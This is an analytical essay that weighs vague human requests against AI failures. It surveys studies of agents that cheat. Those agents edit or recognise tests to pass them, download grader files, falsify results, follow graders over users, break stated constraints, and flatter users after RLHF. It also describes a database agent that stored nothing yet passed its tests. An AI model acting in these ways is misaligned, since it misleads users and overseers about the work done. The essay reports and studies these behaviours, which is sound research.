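*Truthgate* (2026) reports that frontier models often pass ImpossibleBench's problems by methods such as editing the tests or writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. The explicit rule is important because without it, an agent could reasonably suppose that the test was right and the written description was out of date.

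Telling AI systems what is wanted has had varying success elsewhere. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its AI judges classified the final solution as reward hacking in 57.1% of their decisions. A prompt that stressed valid work lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* found that small changes in wording had large effects across four scenarios, but OpenAI's o3 often cheated even when told not to. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety was more hopeful in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, saying that instructions like "Do your own work" sometimes manage the problem.

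These prompts also differ in how much they tell the agent. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) varies this deliberately. It gives agents 89 computer tasks with a planted weakness, and the warnings range from a vague statement that a vulnerability may exist to an explicit description of it. An agent that obeys only the explicit warning might not have realised that the shortcut was off limits, but misunderstanding doesn't explain why an agent would exploit the weakness after reading its description. The benchmark doesn't count other kinds of cheating, so its rates could be too low.

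### How often agents cross a stated line

The AI security company Gray Swan runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of how leading models behave. One of its tests measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates from 0.8% to 62.8%.

The scenarios seem to have made the intent plain. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model tested on the same benchmark, explains that an agent can do each task honestly or by "crossing a declared line". An agent that crosses a declared line has usually ignored the rule or lost track of it. Some agents may have misjudged whether an action crossed the line, but that is unlikely to explain most of a rate above 50%.

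Every model faced the same 25 scenarios, so unclear wording could raise all the rates, but it can't by itself explain why one model cheated nearly 80 times as often as another. The weaker models might be worse at understanding the rules. Asking each model to say what the rules allowed before it started would test that.

Gray Swan built the scenarios around opportunities to cheat, so the rates don't apply to every request. They apply to occasions when cheating is possible and tempting. In a passage that TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes, Gray Swan argues that agents meet such chances "many times a day in ordinary work" and that the rate to aim for is very close to 0%. An agent that met 50 such chances a day and behaved as it did in the test would cross the line this often:

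| Model | Cheating rate | Times a day, with 50 chances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 25 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 31 |

The 50 is invented, and the table counts instances of cheating but doesn't measure how much each one harms the user. Frequent disregard on trivial matters could still contribute little to the AI-side gap. But the original claim depends greatly on which model someone uses. Disregard could plausibly be a small part of the AI-side gap with GPT-6.2 Astra, but that would be hard to believe of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

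Other tests give higher rates even for good models. *CheatBench* (2026), from the Center for AI Safety, measures how often agents violate expectations of honest work across ten kinds of task. IT Brew reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, and that Grok had the highest at 78%. Expectations can be less explicit than stated limits, which might explain part of the difference from Gray Swan's results, although the tasks also differ. But some expectations are obvious without being stated. Mazeika's team had earlier seen an agent fake a 3D rendering with an image generator, which few clients would think to forbid.

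There is less evidence from ordinary use. Rogero reports that the research group Transluce searched records of real coding sessions for agents that lied about their success or weakened the checks on their work. In nearly 2% of the sessions in one collection, the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. Because the agents were doing real work, this figure is closer to what users experience than the rates from tests with planted temptations.

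It is also unclear whether models disregard requests less as they improve. Rogero cites a report by the coding company Cursor in which more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench found the same pattern except among Claude models, while SpecBench found the opposite. Models that understand requests better therefore don't reliably behave better. This is roughly what one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument, though it doesn't show that better understanding can't come with better behavior.

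### Models that follow the grader

Developers train many models by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (often an automatic program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model could learn to do what its developers intend, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

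Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model was following its grader or its users by changing what it believed about each. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as research papers, company style guides and transcripts of staff meetings. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another. The other's implied the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style it associated with the grader, the difference between their code showed how strongly the model followed the grader over users.

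The styles had no right answer. One was a choice between single and double quotation marks, and another was whether to build a list in a compact expression or a longer loop. For a style $f$, a grader $G$ and another authority $D$, the measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is the share of programs written in style $f$. In the first term the grader prefers $f$ and the other authority prefers the alternative, written $\neg f$. In the second they swap. A positive result means the model sides with the grader. For the main coding results, Højmark and colleagues converted both shares to log-odds, because a share already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

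About 4,600 documents taught the model each set of preferences, because a model that only read an odd preference in its prompt might not believe it, or might recognise a test and give the answer it thought the testers wanted. The documents described only what the authorities wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the model couldn't copy an example. Both authorities had to appear together because a model that learned only one party's preference tended to assume that others shared it. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured one style and concluded that the leadership wanted it too.

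To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

They then studied versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader against users and leadership. Their choices between two authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the models weren't just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

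Another test used a preference for honesty, which matters more than a preference about quotation marks. The model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could complete the task only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion and leadership preferred honesty | Broke it when the preferences were reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
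| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's reasoning often made the choice explicit, so it understood what its developers wanted but did something else. The 9% is only weak reassurance, because in that condition only the grader rewarded honesty. The model's honesty there seems to have depended on what it predicted would score well. Højmark and colleagues found a similar effect from training a model to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to reward hack.

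Individual transcripts make misreading an even less likely explanation. In one, a user asked for an odd number, but information attached to the request showed that a grader was rewarding even ones. The model explicitly set the user's request aside to satisfy the grader. Højmark and colleagues chose their transcripts as striking examples, but across their tests of this kind, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42% of runs.

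The results apply to coding tasks and to intermediate versions that users never received, and o3 is now old. Released models go through further training, and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% suggests that this can work well. But a model that follows graders could also do well on a test of cheating by recognising that it is a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the conflict between grader and user directly in the prompt, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and submitted the code the user would prefer. Asking a model what someone wanted could be unreliable for the same reason, since the model may have learned that evaluators like answers that disavow cheating.

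Some newer models still show an interest in graders. Beam, an open model announced in October 2026, searched for files that might contain graders or expected answers while designing pieces of DNA, but found nothing that helped, according to *Beam Model Technical Report*. GLM-5.2 hardly discussed grading and succeeded in every attempt, so a model can do the work without this habit.

### Loose instructions and eager readings

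Some apparent disregard may come from an AI reading a loose instruction too broadly. Suppose the office manager writes "Just get it booked, whatever it takes", and the agent pays a £200 deposit. The agent misread her if it thought she had waived her usual rule about approving spending, but disregarded her if it knew she would object. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases in which its own agents had taken routine instructions as permission to do things the company didn't want.

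In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a check or finding the answer in nearby data. In 72% of reward hacking cases, the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale. Thaman takes this as a sign that models often see the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. Rogero cites the same figure when discussing cheating that looks deliberate. A stated rationale fits both views, because people give reasons for things they believe are allowed and for things they know are not. To tell which view is right, researchers would need to separate rationales in which the model claims the shortcut is allowed from those in which it admits to breaking a rule.

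Apparent cheating on a benchmark can also come from a badly specified task. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined agents that received credit without meeting a task's intended requirements, and counts this as reward hacking only when the record shows that an improper method produced the score. One agent met that standard by downloading the test file that would grade it, asking for the "verbatim" text, and copying the expected values into its answer. Another agent's unsupported claims passed the check, but the paper treats this as a fault in the task or its checker because nothing showed that the agent was targeting a known weakness.

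Even people can be unsure which methods are legitimate. In some *BAITBENCH* tasks, the data that tests a program contains near-copies of the data that trains it, and an agent can score well by exploiting the overlap. Judges found reward hacking in 72.5% of their decisions on those tasks. A scientist who wants predictions for new cases would object to this method, but someone who wants the highest score in a competition might not. If the request and context don't make clear what the user wants, the agent should ask. The judges also needed a separate rule for tasks with no real pattern to find, where agents often read the hidden answers. They counted this as reward hacking only if the final solution used the answers, and the rate on those tasks was 16.3%.

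Counting such cases as misreading still attributes the loss to the AI, so it doesn't support the claim that people not knowing what they want is the larger gap. The cases would support that claim only if even the ideal reader were unsure what the person wanted. That seems unlikely in most cases where agents falsify results or alter their own tests, because few people want either.

Misreading and disregard need different remedies, however. Clearer instructions and better questions can prevent over-eager readings, but preventing disregard requires developers to change how they train and monitor models. Running the same task with a loose instruction and with an explicit rule would roughly separate the two problems. If an agent crossed the line in 30% of runs with the loose instruction and 12% with the explicit rule, those 12 points would be hard to attribute to unclear wording, provided the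 agent could have stopped and reported that the task was unfinished. The other 18 points could reflect misreading, or disregard that the explicit rule prevented.

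## Studies that measure both gaps on the same tasks

Researchers can compare the two gaps by giving an AI the same task twice, once with all the information it needs and once with some of it withheld, and scoring both attempts against the full version. The drop in the score measures the effect of the missing information. Missing information can't explain the failures that remain when the AI has everything it needs, so those failures measure the AI's contribution.

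Suppose an agent makes a suitable booking in 80 of 100 attempts when the office manager mentions the trains, and in 50 when she doesn't. Leaving out the trains lowers the success rate by 30 points, and the agent's own failures account for the other 20. The 30 points measure the effect of the omission with this particular agent. That isn't quite the human-side gap, because an ideal reader might have found the train times in her email or asked when people had to leave.

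### Forty-eight tasks with something missing

*AM-Bench*, the largest study of this kind, uses seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks, such as scheduling a meeting or setting the permissions on a folder. One version is complete. Each of the other six blurs or removes either the goal, the context (such as which data to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do. The researchers ran every version three times with each combination of five models and four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with information and carries out its actions), for a total of 20,160 runs.

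A run counts as a success only if the agent completes the task and meets every constraint in the full version, including any missing from the agent's version.

| Version of the task | Completed | Complied | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal blurred | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context blurred | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
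| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints blurred | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Blurred or missing goals lowered completion by an average of 57.2 points. Blurred or missing constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points but compliance by 73.0. People will usually notice when they leave the goal unclear, because the job doesn't get done, but they may never learn that the agent broke a constraint they forgot to mention, because they still get a finished job.

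With full information, the agents failed 23.5% of the time. Across the six incomplete versions, they succeeded 19.7% of the time on average, 56.8 points lower than with the complete one. This drop from the missing words is about 2.4 times the agents' failure rate with full information. The drop was also larger than 23.5 points in each of the six versions. At face value, this is good evidence for the claim.

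The 23.5 points consist almost entirely of unfinished work. In 15% of cases, a model and harness failed a full task in all three tries, and the other 8.5 points came from tasks they completed only some of the time. Excluding runs that hit the five-minute limit, the success rate was 79.2%. Agents broke a constraint in only 1.3% of the full runs. In the full version of the meeting task, however, agents were told that they didn't need the forbidden tools, so they had little reason to open them. Some models disregarded constraints far more often in Gray Swan's tests, which give agents a reason to cheat. The gap on the AI side would probably be larger on tasks like those.

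The 56.8 points are also a poor estimate of the human-side gap. Agents sometimes stopped to ask for the missing information, but nobody replied and the run usually counted as a failure. The researchers estimated the effect of replies by giving each of these runs the agent's average score on the full version. By this estimate, replies would have raised success with a missing goal from 12.5% to 36.6%, and success over the six versions by about 9 points on average. This is probably slightly too high, since it assumes complete answers and ignores any constraint the agent broke before asking.

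Most agents rarely asked questions. With three of the harnesses, agents asked questions in 8.5% to 10.7% of incomplete runs, and with the fourth, NullClaw, in 26.6%. The choice of harness affected this rate more than the choice of model did.

Agents lost 80.3 points in total on the incomplete versions: 56.8 from the missing words and 23.5 that they would have lost anyway. If an ideal reader with the same practical skill as these agents could recover 17 of the 56.8 points by reading more carefully or asking questions, the two gaps would be equal at about 40 points each. The agents would have recovered an estimated 9 points if the questions they asked had been answered. With unlimited questions, an ideal reader would recover all 56.8 points, leaving no human-side gap. The 20,160 runs are therefore consistent with either gap being larger.

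Constraints are a harder case, because an agent has to suspect that a rule exists before it can ask about it. In the full version of the meeting task, the agent must not open certain protected files. The version with missing constraints omits this rule and adds an instruction to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful", which describes the protected files. An ideal reader would probably have opened them too, so this isn't misreading. But because the added instruction leads the agent to break the rule, the 0% success rate is weak evidence of what happens when someone merely forgets to mention a constraint.

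*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests agents on running live software systems, using 69 groups of matched tasks that vary how clear the instruction is while keeping the correct action the same. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly because the target was described unclearly. Cues about how much an action could affect made little difference. A careful assistant would check more often before a drastic action than before a trivial one, so at least some of these errors look like misreading.

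Better models don't necessarily handle incomplete requests better. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two most successful models in *AM-Bench* with full information, but they came fourth and last of the five on the incomplete versions. If that pattern is general, more capable models would shrink the 23.5-point gap faster than the 56.8-point gap, but five models are too few to be confident that it is.

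### When agents can ask for what is missing

In *LHAW*, unlike *AM-Bench*, a simulated user answers the agents' questions. Its tasks come from MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools; SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real software problems; and TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work. The table gives the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in three tries.

| Tasks | Model | Full request | Details removed | Details removed, may ask |
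|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.5% | 31.8% | 38.9% |

On the software problems, GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher on the shortened requests when it could ask questions than it did on the full requests. This is probably due to chance, or to the 100 shortened requests coming from only 75 original tasks. Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing because it asked the user questions in only 11% of its attempts, compared with 81% for GPT-5.2. But on MCP-Atlas, Sonnet asked in 73% of attempts and gained 32 points, so it could evidently ask questions and use the answers. Its 17-point loss on the software problems therefore looks like misreading.

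Which gap is larger depends on the set of tasks. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 failed none of the fully specified requests and lost 53 points when details were missing. On TheAgentCompany, it failed 38.5% of the fully specified requests and lost about 30 points when details were missing, so its own failures were the larger gap there. Four of the five models showed the same reversal.

Much of this follows from how the researchers chose the tasks. For MCP-Atlas, they kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could all solve with full information, which set the gap on the AI side to zero for those three models. TheAgentCompany's tasks were too hard for that rule, so they kept tasks on which models completed at least half of the intermediate steps on average. This suited their aim of studying how agents respond to missing information, because tasks that agents fail anyway would have obscured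 those responses. But it makes the study unsuitable for ranking the gaps. The researchers also counted a task as solved if a model succeeded once in three tries, which hides inconsistency and makes the AI gap look even smaller.

The researchers also chose which details to omit. They first ran agents on each shortened request and classed it as critical if every attempt failed, harmless if the agents reliably filled in the missing detail, and divergent if results varied. Then they picked 50 critical, 30 divergent and 20 harmless requests for MCP-Atlas. The drop would have been different with another mix or another number of deletions. Opus 4.5 solved 60.5% of the tasks with one detail missing and 38.7% with two.

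*LHAW* excludes from its final test any shortened request that still makes sense as a different task. For example, if someone who wants a list of users aged 18 to 34 asks for "all users", an agent can carry out the request without noticing anything wrong. Of 233 shortened requests from TheAgentCompany, 18 were excluded for this reason. These are the omissions that even an ideal reader is least likely to catch, so the study leaves out some of the clearest examples of a human-side gap.

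The researchers also varied what they told Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When told that the user was sitting and waiting to help, Sonnet asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and its score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When told that the user was a busy executive, it asked 124 questions and its score rose by 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions added about 9 points. Whether to attribute the loss of those 9 points to the AI or to the executive depends on how much an interruption would burden the executive, as with the question about Friday in the flight example.

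### The causes of 170 failed runs

In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) collected 170 failed agent runs. Annotators read each run to find the first mistake the agent never recovered from, and gave that mistake one of nine labels. Three people working independently on 30 of the runs nearly always agreed on the label.

The runs come from four collections: customer service for an online shop, fault diagnosis in cloud computing, web and file tasks, and a mixture from two earlier studies. Grouping the nine labels gives this picture:

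| Cause of the failure | Shop | Cloud faults | Web and files | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request lacked something | 33% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| The agent misread the goal | 15% | 0% | 9% | 7% |
| The agent made another error | 44% | 67% | 61% | 87% |
| Something outside blocked the agent | 8% | 14% | 30% | 4% |

The most common other errors were misinterpreting a tool's output and departing from the agreed plan. Across all four collections, the annotators blamed an incomplete request for about 12% of failures and the agent's own errors for about 73%. That is about six to one against the claim, whereas the ratio in *AM-Bench* was more than two to one in favour.

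Both results depend on where the tasks came from. In *AM-Bench*, researchers deliberately removed information from six of every seven task versions. Many of the web tasks and mathematics problems in *AGENTRX* come from benchmarks whose questions are meant to be complete, so it is unsurprising that nobody blamed the request for failures on them. In the shop and cloud tasks, which are closer to ordinary work, the request was blamed for a third and a fifth of failures, respectively.

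Even those shares overstate the human side. Following their checklist, annotators attributed a failure to the incomplete request if the agent went ahead without a necessary detail or didn't ask for it when it should have. But in the shop tasks, the agent could have asked a simulated customer. Failing to ask then counts as misreading, so some or all of that third belongs to the AI. The shop runs also used GPT-4o, which is now very old, and newer models may fail for other reasons.

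The annotators assign each run only one cause, although a vague request and a careless agent can cause a failure together. They attribute the whole loss to whichever mistake first became impossible to undo, whereas Shapley averaging would divide it between the two.

Annotators took 62.5 hours to read the failed runs, so Barke and colleagues built an automatic judge to do the same job. On the shop tasks, the judge never agreed with the annotators when they had blamed an incomplete request, in three rounds of judging under each of two set-ups. Researchers who use such judges to survey thousands of failures could easily conclude that unclear requests cause none of them.

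### The database that stored nothing

The computer scientist Ion Stoica described a case that illustrates the problem of assigning blame (Lorica, 2026, *One question I'd ask every team building agents*). A coding agent made a simple database about six times faster. The new version passed its tests, but it had stopped storing data. The test values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each one on request.

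Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, including Stoica, discuss the case in *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026). They use the term "requirement gap" for the difference between what people want and what they write down. The written requirements left out that the database had to keep whatever values its users supplied, and the researchers admit they hadn't thought to include it. The predictable test data was a second fault, which they call a "model gap" because the test conditions didn't match real use. Fixing either fault would have left the other in place.

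On this account, the people left something out. But Krentsel and colleagues also say that a human expert would probably reject a database that never stores anything, however fast it is, because keeping data is basic common sense. An ideal reader would know what a database is for and lose nothing through the omission, so the human-side gap is zero and the whole loss comes from the AI. The published accounts don't show whether the agent realised that its users would want their data back, so we can't tell whether it misread them or disregarded what they wanted.

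The same paper includes other kinds of omission. A request for a database that can "put and get values" doesn't say whether the values must survive a crash. Some databases keep permanent records and others hold temporary copies, so even an ideal reader might have to ask. Or a company may realise that it wants a person to approve large refunds only after an agent has paid out its first four-figure one. The request left out the approval rule because nobody had thought of it yet. All of these are requirement gaps, but the earlier example is entirely the AI's fault, the database gap depends on whether the AI may ask, and the refund gap is largely the person's.

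The label "requirement gap" can even cover cases where an agent disregards a limit it knows about. Krentsel and colleagues trace the break-in at Hugging Face partly to a requirement gap, because agents were rewarded for obtaining solutions but weren't told that they had to find them inside the test environment. Yet at least one of those agents already knew that its exploit was out of scope, so stating the limit in the instructions would have given it no new information. A study that counted all requirement gaps as the human side would therefore include some of the worst behaviour on the AI side.

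Some evidence suggests that software can supply the missing common sense. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026), which Krentsel and colleagues cite for the database case, describes Jitskit, a system that builds databases to order. It includes an automatic auditor that looks for tests the program might fail. For all 18 specifications, Jitskit's databases passed all the tests and ran faster than the best existing ones. Without this help, the coding agent Claude Code either cheated or produced databases that performed worse. Krentsel and colleagues caution that extra AI reviewers may overlook the same omission if they work from the same incomplete requirements. An auditor should do best where the missing requirement is common knowledge, as it was here, and worst where only the user knows it.

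### Specification errors when people did the building

Engineers have worked from incomplete requirements for decades, and their records offer a rough baseline. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, analysed 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* gives the primary causes:

| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
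|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after the system was in use | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

HSE's *Out of control* (2003) repeats a 1995 analysis in which errors in deciding what to build caused three times as many incidents as errors in building it. The sample is small and old. The ratio is consistent with the claim that people not knowing what they want is the larger gap, but the builders were people, who share far more background with their clients than an AI agent does.

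Incidents are a biased sample of errors, though. Engineers test a system against its specification before anyone uses it. This catches many mistakes in how the system was built but few in the specification itself, because a system that follows a bad specification passes. The mistakes that survive to cause an accident will therefore be disproportionately about what to build. The errors that testing catches can be serious and numerous, but they would not appear in a list of accidents like HSE's. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), a summary of Robyn Lutz's 1993 study of spacecraft software, counts 87 safety-related errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, all from testing before the software was in use.

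An inadequate specification isn't always the client's fault. In engineering, professionals usually write the specification, and part of their job is to find out what the client hasn't said. According to FMLink, the HSE guide shows that simple precautions could have prevented the incidents. If so, an ideal reader would have avoided many of them, so part of the 44% is the human equivalent of an AI misreading people.

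Lutz and Mikulski report in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* that even engineers on complex projects such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after the system is in use. No amount of questioning at the start would have revealed these requirements, because nobody knew them yet.

If agents make fewer mistakes in carrying out tasks, incomplete requests will account for a growing share of the remaining failures, even if people write exactly as they do now. The share could rise from AgentRx's 12% to HSE's 44% without unclear requests doing any more harm than before. A larger share would still be a reason to look at how people write requests.

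### From test tasks to ordinary requests

A matched study measures what an omission costs when it happens, but not how often it happens. The average drop in *AM-Bench* can still show how common such omissions would have to be. Suppose a share $p$ of everyday requests lack something as important as the researchers removed, and the rest are complete. Over all requests, the missing words cost $56.8p$ points on average, and the agents' own failures cost 23.5. The first figure is larger only if

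$$p > \frac{23.5}{56.8} \approx 41\%.$$

If a typical omission caused half as large a drop as those in the study, the share would have to exceed 83%. This still attributes the whole drop to the person, the assumption most favourable to the claim.

Nobody has measured $p$. Wen and colleagues studied only questions that people had gone on to rewrite, and most of those lacked a detail rather than the whole goal. Some of the omissions in *AM-Bench* are much more drastic. One task is to count the lines in a file. The version with the goal missing, which few people would send, gives the file's location and what the agent must not open or include, but not what to do with the file.

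Measurements of the AI's failures also contain errors. SWE-bench, a widely used set of software problems, originally had vague descriptions and tests that rejected correct solutions, so an agent could fail a task without doing anything wrong. This made AI failures look too common. Developers removed many of these tasks in a screened version, but according to research that Krentsel and colleagues cite, 7.8% of the solutions that pass there fail the original developers' own tests. Counting those solutions as correct makes AI failures look too rare.

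Like other experiments that hide information, *AM-Bench* and *LHAW* assume that the person has already decided what they want. The researchers made every incomplete request from a complete task, so the loss from unformed wants is zero by design in both studies. The strong form of the claim is about that loss.

The assumption can also make omissions look worse than they are. When the goal in the file task is vague instead of missing, the request is to "pick a suitable summary" of the file. Only a line count passes, so an agent that writes a clear paragraph about the contents fails. A real person who sent that request might have had nothing more definite in mind, and would probably have been happy with the paragraph.

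## How unclear wants enter training

Developers train AI systems on people's judgements, so human mistakes can become part of how an AI behaves. If those judgements don't reflect what people want, the AI may later fail a user whose request is clear. Matched studies, however, treat the person and the AI as separate sources of loss.

### From comparisons to scores

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) divides training on human feedback into three stages. First, developers train a language model on example requests paired with good answers. Next, raters, who are usually paid, compare two answers to the same request and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a *reward model*, a second program that scores any answer. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from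 the first-stage model.

To turn choices into scores, developers need a formula that links the two. The usual one, the Bradley–Terry model, is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B. $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the values of the two answers, and $\beta$ is how reliably raters choose the more valuable one. When $\beta$ is 1, raters choose A half the time if the answers have equal value, 73% of the time if A is worth one point more, and 88% of the time if it is worth two points more. When $\beta$ is 0, they choose at random.

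Developers apply the formula in reverse, working out scores from raters' choices. If raters chose A over B 73% of the time, A should score one point higher. This works if raters have a settled value for each answer and make only random mistakes. Such raters can often choose the worse answer when the two are close, but never more than half the time. But if most raters choose the worse answer, the reward model will give it the higher score.

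### A flattering answer

Suppose someone shows an AI a business plan with a serious flaw. One answer praises the plan and the other points out the flaw. Raters working quickly choose the praise 70% of the time, but if they had time to reflect, 80% would choose the criticism. Based on those reflective choices, the criticism should score 1.4 points higher. But the developers see only the quick choices, which make the praise score 0.85 points higher.

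| Comparisons | Chose praise | Estimated lead for praise | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 0.85 | −0.5 to 2.2 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.85 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 0.85 | 0.8 to 0.9 |

After ten comparisons, a careful developer would still think the criticism might be the better answer, but after 10,000 they would wrongly rule that out.

The final stage of training can then exaggerate the raters' preference. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of it with unlimited data. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In this version, training multiplies the model's original probability of giving an answer $y$ by a factor that grows with its score, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

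$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{t\,r(y)}$$

Here $t$ is how hard the developers push the model towards high scores. A model that originally praised the business plan half the time praises it 70% of the time when $t$ is 1, which matches the raters, and 93% of the time when $t$ is 3.

Shapira and colleagues also tested existing reward models on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Agreeing earned the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others. Although the reward models scored correction higher on most questions, a model that had gone through the final stage of training agreed with users' mistakes more often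 than its first-stage version did.

They suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief. They haven't tested this, but if they're right, it would matter for any company that trains on its users' thumbs-up ratings.

### How consistent raters are

People often contradict their own earlier ratings. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had people choose between answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had originally called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. If we ignore ties, 68% is what we would expect from people who pick their real favourite 80% of the time, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Random errors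 of that size do little harm in a large collection of ratings.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found some much larger contradictions in two existing datasets of scores from 0 to 100. In PRISM, where people rate chatbot answers, the same person's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of 683 pairs. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, scores for requests that differed only in wording were more than 15 points apart in 29% of cases. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, the maximum harm score, and a reworded version at 0.

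The greeting matters little, because a person who doesn't care which greeting they get loses nothing. The harm scores are more worrying, because their errors don't seem to cancel out. The less consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. This doesn't show which verdicts were right, since someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful will look consistent partly because their scores have little room to rise.

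Raters also disagree with each other. According to *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), moderately reliable preferences about audio require three or four raters per item, and good reliability costs about nine times as much as a single rater. This implies that one rater's reliability is only about 0.25, on a common scale where 0.5 is moderate, 0.75 is good and 1 is perfect. Hesitation may help identify weak preferences, since raters in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) who went back and forth between two answers at least twice disagreed with others more often.

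People's general preferences seem much steadier. *PRISM-X* (2026) returned to people from the PRISM study after about 22 months and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave. Of 530 people, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Seeing their old answer probably made it easier to agree, as the experiments on choice blindness suggest. But people may well have settled views about how an AI should behave in general without being sure whether a particular answer deserves a rating of 54 or 87.

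Errors that many raters share are a bigger problem for training than disagreement, because developers can see disagreement and collect more ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that a shared error doesn't average out, and that quality checks based on agreement won't remove it. If every rater chose to praise the business plan, they would look perfectly reliable by those checks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk are concerned that stressful working conditions cause a shared error by affecting what raters prefer, but this is still a hypothesis.

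### Two readings of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that an AI can't tell from behaviour alone which of a person's choices were mistakes, however long it watches. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions and includes every bias and error. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi = p(R)$, and many different pairs of planner and reward function produce the same behaviour.

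Suppose the office manager has booked the loud pizzeria four times. One reading is that she likes it and chooses what she likes. The opposite reading is that she dislikes it and reliably chooses what she dislikes. Armstrong and Mindermann construct such an opposite for any person. They define a planner $-p$ that treats every reward function as $p$ would treat its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

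Both readings predict every booking she has made or will make, so watching her for longer won't show which is right. Yet an AI that acted on the wrong one would give her the opposite of what she wants.

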